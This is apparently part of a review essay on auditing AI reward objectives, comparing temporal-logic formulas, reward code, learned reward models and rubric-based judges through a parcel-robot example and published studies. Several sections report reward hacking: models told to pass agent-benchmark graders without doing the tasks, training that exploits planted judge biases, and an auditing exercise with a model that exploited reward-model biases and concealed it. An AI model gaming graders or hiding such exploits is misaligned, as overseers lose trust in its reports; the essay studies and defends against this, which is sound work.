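| LTL formula | Does any trace satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Arbitrary program | Does its output ever have a given property? | Undecidable |

In theory, checking an LTL formula is at least as hard as checking a neural network, since every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. In practice, formulas have the advantage because they are smaller and their symbols have known meanings. The parcel formula has four symbols, while a learned reward model may have millions of weights or more, and the difficulty grows with the size of what is being checked. A reviewer can also use the word "wet" in a query to a solver, but for a network that reads camera frames, the reviewer would first have to describe every wet floor in terms of pixels. Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best methods for verifying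 neural-network policies could handle only simple properties. Policies choose actions rather than assign rewards, but a learned reward model is the same kind of network.

All these queries concern only the objective. Proving that a trained agent will satisfy it is a separate, much larger problem that requires a model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs.

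### Interpretability claimed and untested

Siu and colleagues found little evidence for the claim that people can read logical specifications. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications.

Siu and colleagues checked whether each of these 25 papers cited social-science research showing that its way of making things interpretable suits human readers. Three papers did, but none of the three built the findings into its method. Siu and colleagues also looked for experiments in which anyone other than a paper's authors tried to interpret the specifications, and found none.

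The survey is small, covers one database and doesn't include the newer papers. It shows that the field had asserted the claim without testing it, though the claim could still be true. Siu and colleagues ran their validation experiment to test it.

They also tried to work out what the field means by "interpretable". They concluded that it means most or all of the numbers in a specification have a stated meaning and, sometimes, that the specification isn't too large or complex, although nobody says how large is too large. One formula they quote from this literature depends on whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. A reader can tell what each number refers to and still have little idea what behaviour the whole formula permits.

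Advocates could reply that machine checking doesn't depend on how well people read. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a proof that a system is safe may be extremely difficult to find, but that checking it can take just a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand that code, but they don't have to read the system or the proof.

The parcel example shows how this works on a small scale. Suppose the owner adopts "(not wet) U (delivered and G (not wet))" and a solver reports that no satisfying run ever touches a wet floor. As evidence, it can supply the list of pairs that its search reached:

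- carrying, dry so far
- done, dry so far
- failed, has been wet

An outsider can check this list without trusting the solver. The list includes the starting pair and omits the forbidden one, "done, has been wet". Each of the three pairs has four possible labels, and all twelve resulting moves lead to a pair on the list. If the automata match the formulas, which software can also verify, these checks form a proof that others can repeat when they review an approval.

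The reply is a good defence of machine checking, but it doesn't support the claims in the 25 papers, which were about human readers. People would also still have to read the property being checked, because a proof that an objective satisfies it is only useful to someone who understands it. G (not wet) is easy to read, but Siu and colleagues also quote a formula for a search game that runs to several lines and covers only part of the game's requirements. Properties of that length could be as hard to read as the objective itself.

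## The case that reward code can be audited too

A program has an exact meaning, just as a formula does. The parcel robot's reward function always returns the same number for the same inputs, so reviewers who disagree about what a particular step earns can run it and check. Far more engineers read Python than temporal logic, and they already have tools for testing it. Defenders of reward code need to show only that a competent reviewer can find its faults, not that it is easier to audit than a formula.

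### Two routes to the same address

The parcel function is short enough to analyse completely. It has two `if` statements, so each step follows one of four paths through the code and earns one of four rewards:

| Enters a wet cell | Delivers the parcel | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 |
| yes | no | −1.5 |
| no | yes | 9.5 |
| yes | yes | 8.5 |

A reviewer can give these four cases to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and ask whether a wet route can ever earn more than a dry one. It can. If both routes end in a single delivery, the wet one earns more whenever it saves more than two steps per wet cell. Suppose the wet route takes ten steps and crosses two wet cells, while the dry route takes 16 steps:

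- Wet route: 10 − (10 × 0.5) − (2 × 1) = 3
- Dry route: 10 − (16 × 0.5) = 2

Training would therefore push the robot onto the wet floor, which its owner wanted it never to enter. No single line of the code looks wrong, because the owner does want quick deliveries and dry wheels. The fault is in the relative weights, which make one wet cell as bad as two extra steps.

A larger penalty would help, but the program doesn't contain the information needed to choose it. If avoiding one wet cell can take up to 60 extra steps in this building, the penalty has to exceed 30. Suppose the engineer sets it to 31, and one day there is no dry route. The owner's rule then requires the robot to stay put, losing 0.5 per step until the run ends. The ten-step wet route earns 10 − 5 − 62 = −57. Standing still earns −50 if runs last 100 steps and −100 if they last 200, so the robot obeys the rule in the shorter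 runs and breaks it in the longer ones. The reviewer needs the floor plan and the time limit as well as the code.

Despite Rice's theorem, a solver can analyze a function this simple. Reward code that calls a physics simulator or runs a test suite is usually too complex for a solver, so reviewers have to test it instead.

### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, including comparing two runs. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics or machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the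 authors.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a style of driving as well as its outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | The function ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The function accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly because the function encourages it | No blatant case, one subtle one |
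| 5. Missing attributes | The function ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The function counts one outcome twice | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The authors adjusted the function until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the objective | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first five checks as a fault and failure on the last three as a warning.

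Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that usually helps, to speed up learning. One function's penalty for lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some methods of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Of the ten functions that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight publications discussed such a guarantee.

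For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total. The arithmetic is in the preprint of the same title (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). One of the seven functions came with CARLA, an open driving simulator. That function gives 1 for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 501, and a parked car earns 0. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where rewarding a crash more than staying parked matters less.

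The third check asks how much risk a function accepts. A function for crossing junctions deducts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and staying parked until time runs out earns −1. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

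$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.835$$

The function therefore gives driving a higher expected reward than parking even if about one attempt in six ends in a crash. The most cautious of the nine functions tolerates a collision roughly every kilometre, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

Designers might reply that a heavy collision penalty teaches an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves.

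Outsiders can repeat these calculations, and doing so reveals an error. For the most cautious function, the preprint reports a total of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward function it lists yields about −2,342. The probability that Knox and colleagues report for this function, 0.9617, matches the −2,342 total, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

The other checks rely more on judgement. To test for a loophole, a reviewer takes a run with some undesirable behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and sees whether the original earns more reward. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. In one subtle case, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track because its function rewarded it for doing so. They checked for missing attributes against their own list, which includes obeying the law, fuel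 consumption and passenger experience, and call the exercise highly subjective. The preprint had treated missing attributes only as a warning and given no count. An example of redundancy is a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts the same damage to the car twice.

### Four numbers that experts got wrong

Trial-and-error reward design is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way.

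Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, to write a reward function for a small grid game. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. For each of the 12 placements of food and water, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each function and compared that policy's score in the game with the best possible one. Of the 30 functions, 53 per cent failed for at least one placement.

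One participant's function was:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| fed, thirsty | 0.5 |
| fed, not thirsty | 1.0 |

When food and water are in opposite corners, the agent does best under this sensible-looking ranking by staying at the water, hungry, and collecting 0.5 per step. The walk to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each one, so it arrives able to eat only about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹).

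Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. A reviewer who reads the function as a ranking could miss the fault for the same reason. However, the experiment tested people writing reward functions under time pressure, and reviewers looking for faults might do better. Booth and colleagues' check catches such errors reliably, but it needs a game small enough to solve and an agreed measure of success.

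Training an agent and watching it is a less reliable check. With one reward function that Booth and colleagues tested, agents scored 232,055 on average under one learning algorithm and 107 under another. An agent can therefore do badly even when its reward function is sound. A flawed function can also look sound, because a weak algorithm may never discover a behaviour that the function wrongly rewards.

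### Measuring agreement with the owner

Comparing runs doesn't require any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by total reward, including any discounting. The coefficient is

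$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the function ranks as equal, and Y the pairs that only the person does. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means that the function reverses every preference. Nobody has to write a correct reward function for comparison.

The parcel robot's owner might rank four runs like this:

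| Run | Owner's rank | Reward | Code's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route, 12 steps | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Dry route, 16 steps | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Standing still for 16 steps | 3 | −8 | 4 |
| Wet route, 10 steps, 2 wet cells | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The code ranks four of the six pairs as the owner does and reverses the other two, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Raising the penalty for a wet cell from 1 to 10 lowers the wet route's reward to −15 and brings the coefficient to 1. But the function still gives some wet routes a higher reward than dry ones. A dry route of 40 steps now earns −10, while a ten-step route with one wet cell earns −5. A coefficient of 1 shows only that the function's ranking matches the owner's on the sampled runs, so the test reveals this fault only if someone thinks to include a long detour.

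Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions. They picked functions that trained good agents 41 per cent more often when they could see it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in a reward function for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. All 11 could see which run in each pair an expert preferred and how much reward their own function gave to both. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

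Reviewers can also write tests for behaviour, as programmers write unit tests. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simplified driving tasks, and the researchers counted how often the resulting behaviour violated seven criteria, such as not colliding and not leaving the track. The researchers kept these criteria out of the reward functions. Such requirements are easy to write in temporal logic, so formulas can help audit reward code even when they aren't the objective.

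### Audits of graders

When language models learn to do tasks on a computer, the reward code is often a grader that runs tests on the result. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They instructed three frontier models to pass the graders without doing the tasks, showing them the task descriptions but not the graders' code. The models passed in 4,848 runs, and a language model judged 3,632 of these passes (75 per cent) illegitimate. The illegitimate passes came from 323 tasks, 16 per cent of the tasks audited.

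Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand and found no false alarms. If those tasks are typical, probably no more than about 6 per cent of all flagged tasks are sound. The audit can't show how many faulty tasks the models missed. Since Rajan's count of hackable tasks more than doubled with a stronger attacker, 16 per cent is best treated as a minimum.

The number of hackable tasks also depends on what counts as a separate task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 per cent, but the same number of illegitimate runs, 3,632. Presumably both papers describe the same runs and count the tasks differently. Zhong and colleagues, at least, merged duplicate tasks where benchmarks overlapped.

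Other auditors have found many faults. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites an audit by Wang and colleagues that found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) reports faults in the official graders of six benchmarks, counting only those the researchers confirmed by running a submission. For three of the benchmarks, a language model did part of the audit. It read the graders' code, wrote submissions to test it and reported suspected faults, which a second model then tried to refute. In one of the three, DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one part removed. Unless the removed part was unnecessary, these graders fail to check for something the task requires.

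*Veritas* also tested its auditing model on one grader written to be correct and one with a planted fault. One of each is too few to estimate detection and false-alarm rates.

Training environments can have such faults too. *Avalon-M1* describes a model trained on 147 environments and lists several kinds of reward hacking, including leaked reference answers and lookup tables.

Access to the code helps auditors. On one task, Zhong and colleagues found that models with access to the grader's code exploited a fault twice, while 49 attempts without access missed it. In their automated repair process, which uses this advantage, one model attacks the grader, a second patches it, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, the repairs cut the success rate of publicly reported attacks from 62 per cent to zero. On Terminal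 Bench, they cut it only from 50 to 39 per cent. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a single patch can protect them all, whereas each Terminal Bench task has its own tests.

Patches can introduce new faults. To save computation on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the third model with a check of whether the reference solution still passed. The patches then blocked a legitimate programming method that the reference solution didn't use.

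### Why the faults lasted

Critics of reward code can fairly point out that these faults persisted even though many people had the chance to notice them. The driving reward functions came from published research, and the reviewers either didn't compare the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked or didn't object to the result. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhong and colleagues describe as widely adopted, 13 of 89 tasks were hackable.

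Defenders of reward code can reply that publishing or using a reward function isn't the same as auditing it. Nine of the ten driving papers left out part of the objective, so their readers couldn't have done a full audit. Once Knox and colleagues had the missing details, they needed only a few lines of arithmetic per function. This reply explains the grader faults less well, since users of a benchmark can run its graders. In both cases, people found the faults by deliberately looking for them, so an organisation shouldn't treat wide use of a reward function as evidence that it is sound.

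Rewriting these objectives in logic would not remove every fault either. A formula that requires "never collide" rules out accepting a collision in return for 500 metres of progress, but an engineer can forget passenger comfort in LTL just as in Python. Logical objectives can also fail Knox and colleagues' checks. The parcel robot's reward machine gives 0 both when the robot drives into a wet area and when it never moves, although the owner would rather it stayed put. If an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the address dry, its expected reward is 0.01, which is higher than the reward for staying put, even though the robot would end up on a wet floor 99 times out of 100. An engineer could fix this by deducting reward for the move into "failed", but would then have to decide how much to deduct, as with the Python function.

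## The case that learned reward models can be audited by testing them

An auditor can test a learned reward model even though nobody can read it line by line. The auditor can give it any input and see what reward it returns, as often as computing resources allow, even for runs that no robot has made. The auditor can also compare the model with other reward functions and, to some extent, examine its internal workings. These tests don't require training an agent first. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) suggest that objectives may be simpler than the strategies agents learn for achieving them, so a reward model may be easier to understand than an agent's strategy.

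Sceptics reply that tests find only the faults someone thought to test for. A test of a learned reward model covers one input, whereas a single query to a solver covers every trace of a formula. If 300 randomly drawn tests all give the right result, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong on less than about 1 per cent of inputs drawn the same way. But training searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, so it may lead the agent to the inputs on which the model is wrong.

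### A wet floor that the videos didn't show

Suppose the people who compared clips of the parcel robot watched footage from a ceiling camera. They couldn't see a thin layer of water on the grey floor, so they chose the clips in which the robot made faster progress. The reward model reads the robot's state, which includes a moisture reading for each cell. The robot crossed wet cells in some clips, but the moisture readings were unrelated to people's choices, so after training the readings have almost no effect on the reward.

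The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal this fault, because it measures how well the model predicts people's choices between clips held back from training, and those people couldn't see the water either.

A counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ in only one feature, would reveal it:

1. The auditor takes a recorded run of twelve steps over dry floor, with a moisture reading of 0.1 in every cell. The model gives it a total reward of 5.2.
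2. The auditor copies the run and changes the reading in two cells to 0.8.
3. The model scores the copy and again gives it 5.2.
4. The auditor repeats the test on a few hundred other runs and averages the differences.

When two runs have equal total reward, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person would choose the one that stays dry half the time, but the owner would always choose it. Since the reward model also rewards quick progress, a robot trained on it would go through a puddle whenever that route was shorter.

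If the network read the same camera frames as the people, the auditor would know without a test that the wet and dry runs must get the same reward, because their inputs would be identical. The robot would need another sensor to tell the runs apart.

This auditor knew which reading to change because the owner had a rule about wet areas. For a requirement nobody had written down, the auditor would need another way to choose the tests.

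### Finding out which inputs matter

One way to test a learned reward model is to find the inputs that affect the reward most. Michaud and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. One method calculates how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. Another blurs one region at a time and records the change in reward.

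Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in a simple grid game and in Atari games. In the grid game, the agent earns 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The correct rule compares the goal's position before a move with the agent's position after it, but a saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after the move. They guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

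They tested the guess with hand-made images. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, an agent standing on one of the two earned about 0 instead of 1. In the Atari game Seaquest, the map showed that the network relied mostly on the score display.

Nobody had planted these faults, and the researchers could recognise them because they knew the true reward. They also found that the differences saliency maps reveal may not matter. Agents trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. The fault would matter if, for example, the game had an object that removes every goal, because the agent would be rewarded for reaching that object. Several other standard methods performed poorly, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that interpreting reward functions may require significantly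 different methods from interpreting policies.

### Letting language models propose the tests

The reward models used to train language models score a response to a prompt, so an auditor has to edit text instead of sensor readings. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models both to suggest features and to make the edits:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
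2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes features that may raise the reward.
3. A rewriting model adds each feature to some answers or removes it, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model picks the better one.
5. The program keeps the features that the reward model favours most and the judge least, asks for variations on them, and repeats the tests.

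For a feature A, the program calculates the average difference in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{answer with } A) - r(\text{answer without } A)\big]$$

It also calculates J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A. The feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

The researchers applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a benchmark of reward models at the time. They found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The most surprising was a preference for triple spaces between words, which the program found after one of the sampled answers contained a typo. In a follow-up test, the model gave an average of 2.52 more reward to answers with invented details about a fictitious event. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the model predicts that people would choose the invented version 93 per cent of the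 time, but the judge chose it 16 per cent of the time.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted three biases by adding a bonus for answers that opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headings or contained lists. They tested only whether the second step would propose the right feature. It could do so even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. Each estimate is based on only ten attempts.

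The sceptics' objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Nobody has to think of the fault in advance, but the relevant feature must appear in some of the samples. If all the sampled runs of the parcel robot stay on dry floor, the program is unlikely to generate a test for water.

The method would probably miss the parcel fault for another reason too. The faulty model fails to penalize wet floors but doesn't reward them either, so R(A) is about zero and the feature doesn't count as a bias. To catch this kind of fault, an auditor would also have to flag features that the judge rates as bad but that barely change the reward.

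*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To check an explanation, a rewriting model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. After the explainer was trained on the results of such checks, 38 to 48 per cent of its explanations passed, depending on the models involved, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without this training.

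Using 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding and polished wording. Retraining the model on examples that counter these biases raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain may have come from more data. Their main experiments didn't include planted faults, so we don't know what share of a reward model's biases the method finds.

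Finding a bias also doesn't mean developers will fix it. Researchers have long known that reward models favour long answers and flattery, yet *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that five high-quality models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

Some audits with planted faults examine the trained agent rather than the reward model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four human teams investigated a language model that exploited reward-model biases and concealed that it did so.

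### Trying every one-word answer

If there are few enough possible inputs, an auditor can test them all. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary as an answer.

They tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such prompts. Developers had built some of the models from Meta's Llama language models and others from Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

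To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families, using the same comparisons and settings. The difference was largest at the start, shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating it took around 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any reward training. An auditor who had checked every human comparison would therefore have missed the cause, which was in the pretrained language models.

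Christian and colleagues also ran one test with a planted preference, training a Gemma language model to favour ten words related to authority. They then compared several ways of measuring how it differed from the original, and the measure they adopted recovered the ten words best. Because the test used a language model, it doesn't show how well the search finds planted faults in reward models.

The search is complete only for very short answers. The Llama and Gemma vocabularies share about 85,500 tokens, so there are about 7.3 billion possible two-token answers.

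### Looking inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the response contains a web address". An auditor looks for features that change the reward when switched on or off, reads the texts that activate them, and decides whether those features should affect the reward.

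Results for reward models have been modest so far. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did not find all the features that affected the reward. They were also unsure whether the method was better than reading responses the model scored highly and trying to work out why. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tried the method and found it less useful than their text-based search. Neither group reports a detection rate for planted faults.

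Developers can also build a reward model from named parts, for example by training it to score helpfulness and accuracy separately, then combining the scores using weights that a reviewer can read. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four named measurements to a text-based reward model: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. These improved the model's predictions of people's preferences. But the reward also depends on many unnamed text features and on their interactions with the four measurements, so the four weights explain only part of it. The evaluation measures predictive accuracy and doesn't test whether reviewers could find a planted fault.

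Naming a score also doesn't guarantee that it measures what it should. If developers gave the parcel robot's reward model a separate score called "stays dry" and trained it on the ceiling-camera videos, that score would ignore water too.

A reward tree approximates the whole reward model in a form people can read. Michaud and colleagues describe earlier work by Russell and Santos, who fitted decision trees to a reward function. To do this, an auditor collects many inputs, records the reward for each, and fits a tree of yes-or-no questions that predicts the rewards. For the faulty parcel model, the tree might contain questions about whether the robot delivered the parcel and whether it moved closer to the address, but none about moisture. A reviewer who knew the owner's rule could quickly spot the missing question. However, a tree fitted only to runs on dry floors would also lack that question,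 even if the reward model were sound.

Michaud and colleagues' main objection is that the simplified tree may omit the faults an auditor is looking for. Training the agent on the tree's rewards instead of the network's would remove this problem. Michaud and colleagues don't report testing the trees with planted faults.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An auditor who has a trusted reward function can compare the learned one with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure for this purpose called EPIC, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes its two stages. The first removes potential shaping, one of the kinds of shaping that leave the best policies unchanged. It adds a bonus of the form

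$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

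The distance depends on which steps are compared. A rough illustration, which skips the first stage, is to compare the parcel robot's reward code with a copy that lacks the penalty for wet cells. If the comparison uses 100 steps, of which one delivers the parcel and nine enter wet cells, the correlation is about 0.96 and the distance about 0.14. With only one wet step, the distance falls to 0.05, and with none it is zero. A serious fault can therefore produce only a small distance if it affects few of the steps.

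In the original experiments, EPIC correctly gave a distance of zero for equivalent reward functions that two other measures treated as different. The distance between a learned reward function and the true one also predicted how well agents trained on the learned one would perform. As in tests with planted faults, the researchers knew the right answer. But *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC can give a positive distance for two reward functions that rank all policies identically, and that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that an agent will lose only a small share of the reward it could have earned.

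Michaud and colleagues object, more practically, that people use learned reward models when they can't write down the true reward, so there is usually nothing to compare the model with. An auditor could still compare two learned models and examine the inputs where they disagree, much as a solver compares two engineers' formulas. But if both models had learned from the ceiling-camera videos, both would ignore the water, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

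### Rubrics that people can read and models apply

For open-ended tasks such as answering medical questions, developers can put the criteria into words. A rubric lists what a good response should contain and gives each item a weight. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the response meets. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

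$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not.

A reviewer can read the rubric, but the reward also depends on the judge. The parcel robot's owner could write "never enters a wet area" and give it a high weight. If the judge scored the robot from the ceiling-camera videos, it would mark the criterion as met even when the robot drove through a puddle, so the reward would be wrong despite a correct rubric.

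Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults of this kind by adding 0.5 to the judge's score when a response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They left the rubrics unchanged, so someone who read only the rubrics could not have found the fault. They tried four biases on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, training led to reward hacking, in which the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, a model trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a planted bias.

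Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an automated agent to detect the hacking from training logs. The agent could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its best version estimated when the hacking began to within 20 training steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, the false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also needs a training run to examine, so it can't vet a judge before training. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a way to search for biases in the judge itself, using the judge's explanations of its own mistakes to suggest further biases to test.

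Judges also make mistakes that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, then had three frontier models check the results. They looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
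|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error, in about a third of cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several required parts. A formula can't make this mistake, because "A and B" is false whenever A or B is false. Developers could avoid it by having the judge assess each part separately and then combining the answers with ordinary logic, although the judge could still be wrong about any part.

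A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

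The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown this imbalance caused the decline. But a reviewer could have noticed the imbalance before training by reading the rubrics and adding up the weights, which would be impossible with an ordinary learned reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes an automated way to repair defects in rubrics before training.

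## Whether reviewers read formulas correctly

Reviewers can spot lopsided weights by reading a rubric before training starts. Advocates of logical objectives expect reviewers to learn far more from a formula, because its meaning is exact. Several research groups have tested how well students, researchers and members of the public read formal specifications. Most participants could explain a short formula, but many made mistakes when judging everything a specification permits.

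### From formulas to English and back

In a talk, a roboticist got part of an introduction to LTL wrong, and neither the speaker nor the audience, which was already partly familiar with LTL, noticed. Two computer scientists who were there wondered how common such mistakes were. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes the talk and reports the two years of tests that followed.

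In a preliminary round, 90 students at a US university wrote questions for one another, and the researchers kept the ones that exposed the most misunderstandings. They then tested three more groups, who translated one-line formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The formulas were about coloured lights or, for the last group, the parts of a locomotive.

| Participants | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
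|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew some LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reviewers mostly read formulas, so the middle column matters more for an audit, and the researchers did fairly well there. The true error rate could be lower, because the questions were ones people had already gotten wrong and ordinary formulas may cause fewer mistakes. It could also be higher, because someone can correctly translate "Red U Green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what U requires.

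The last column matters too, because a reviewer who wants a solver to check an objective has to write down the property to check. More than a quarter of the researchers' formulas were wrong. Four of them treated F as if it picked out the first time something happens. One was an attempt to express that the red light is on in exactly one step. Rewritten for a parcel robot that should deliver exactly once, it would be:

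F (delivered and X (G (not delivered)))

This property only requires that some delivery be the last one. Before then, the robot can deliver the parcel, pick it up and deliver it again any number of times, which is the same loophole the reward code had. A solver that checked an objective against this property would also fail to detect it.

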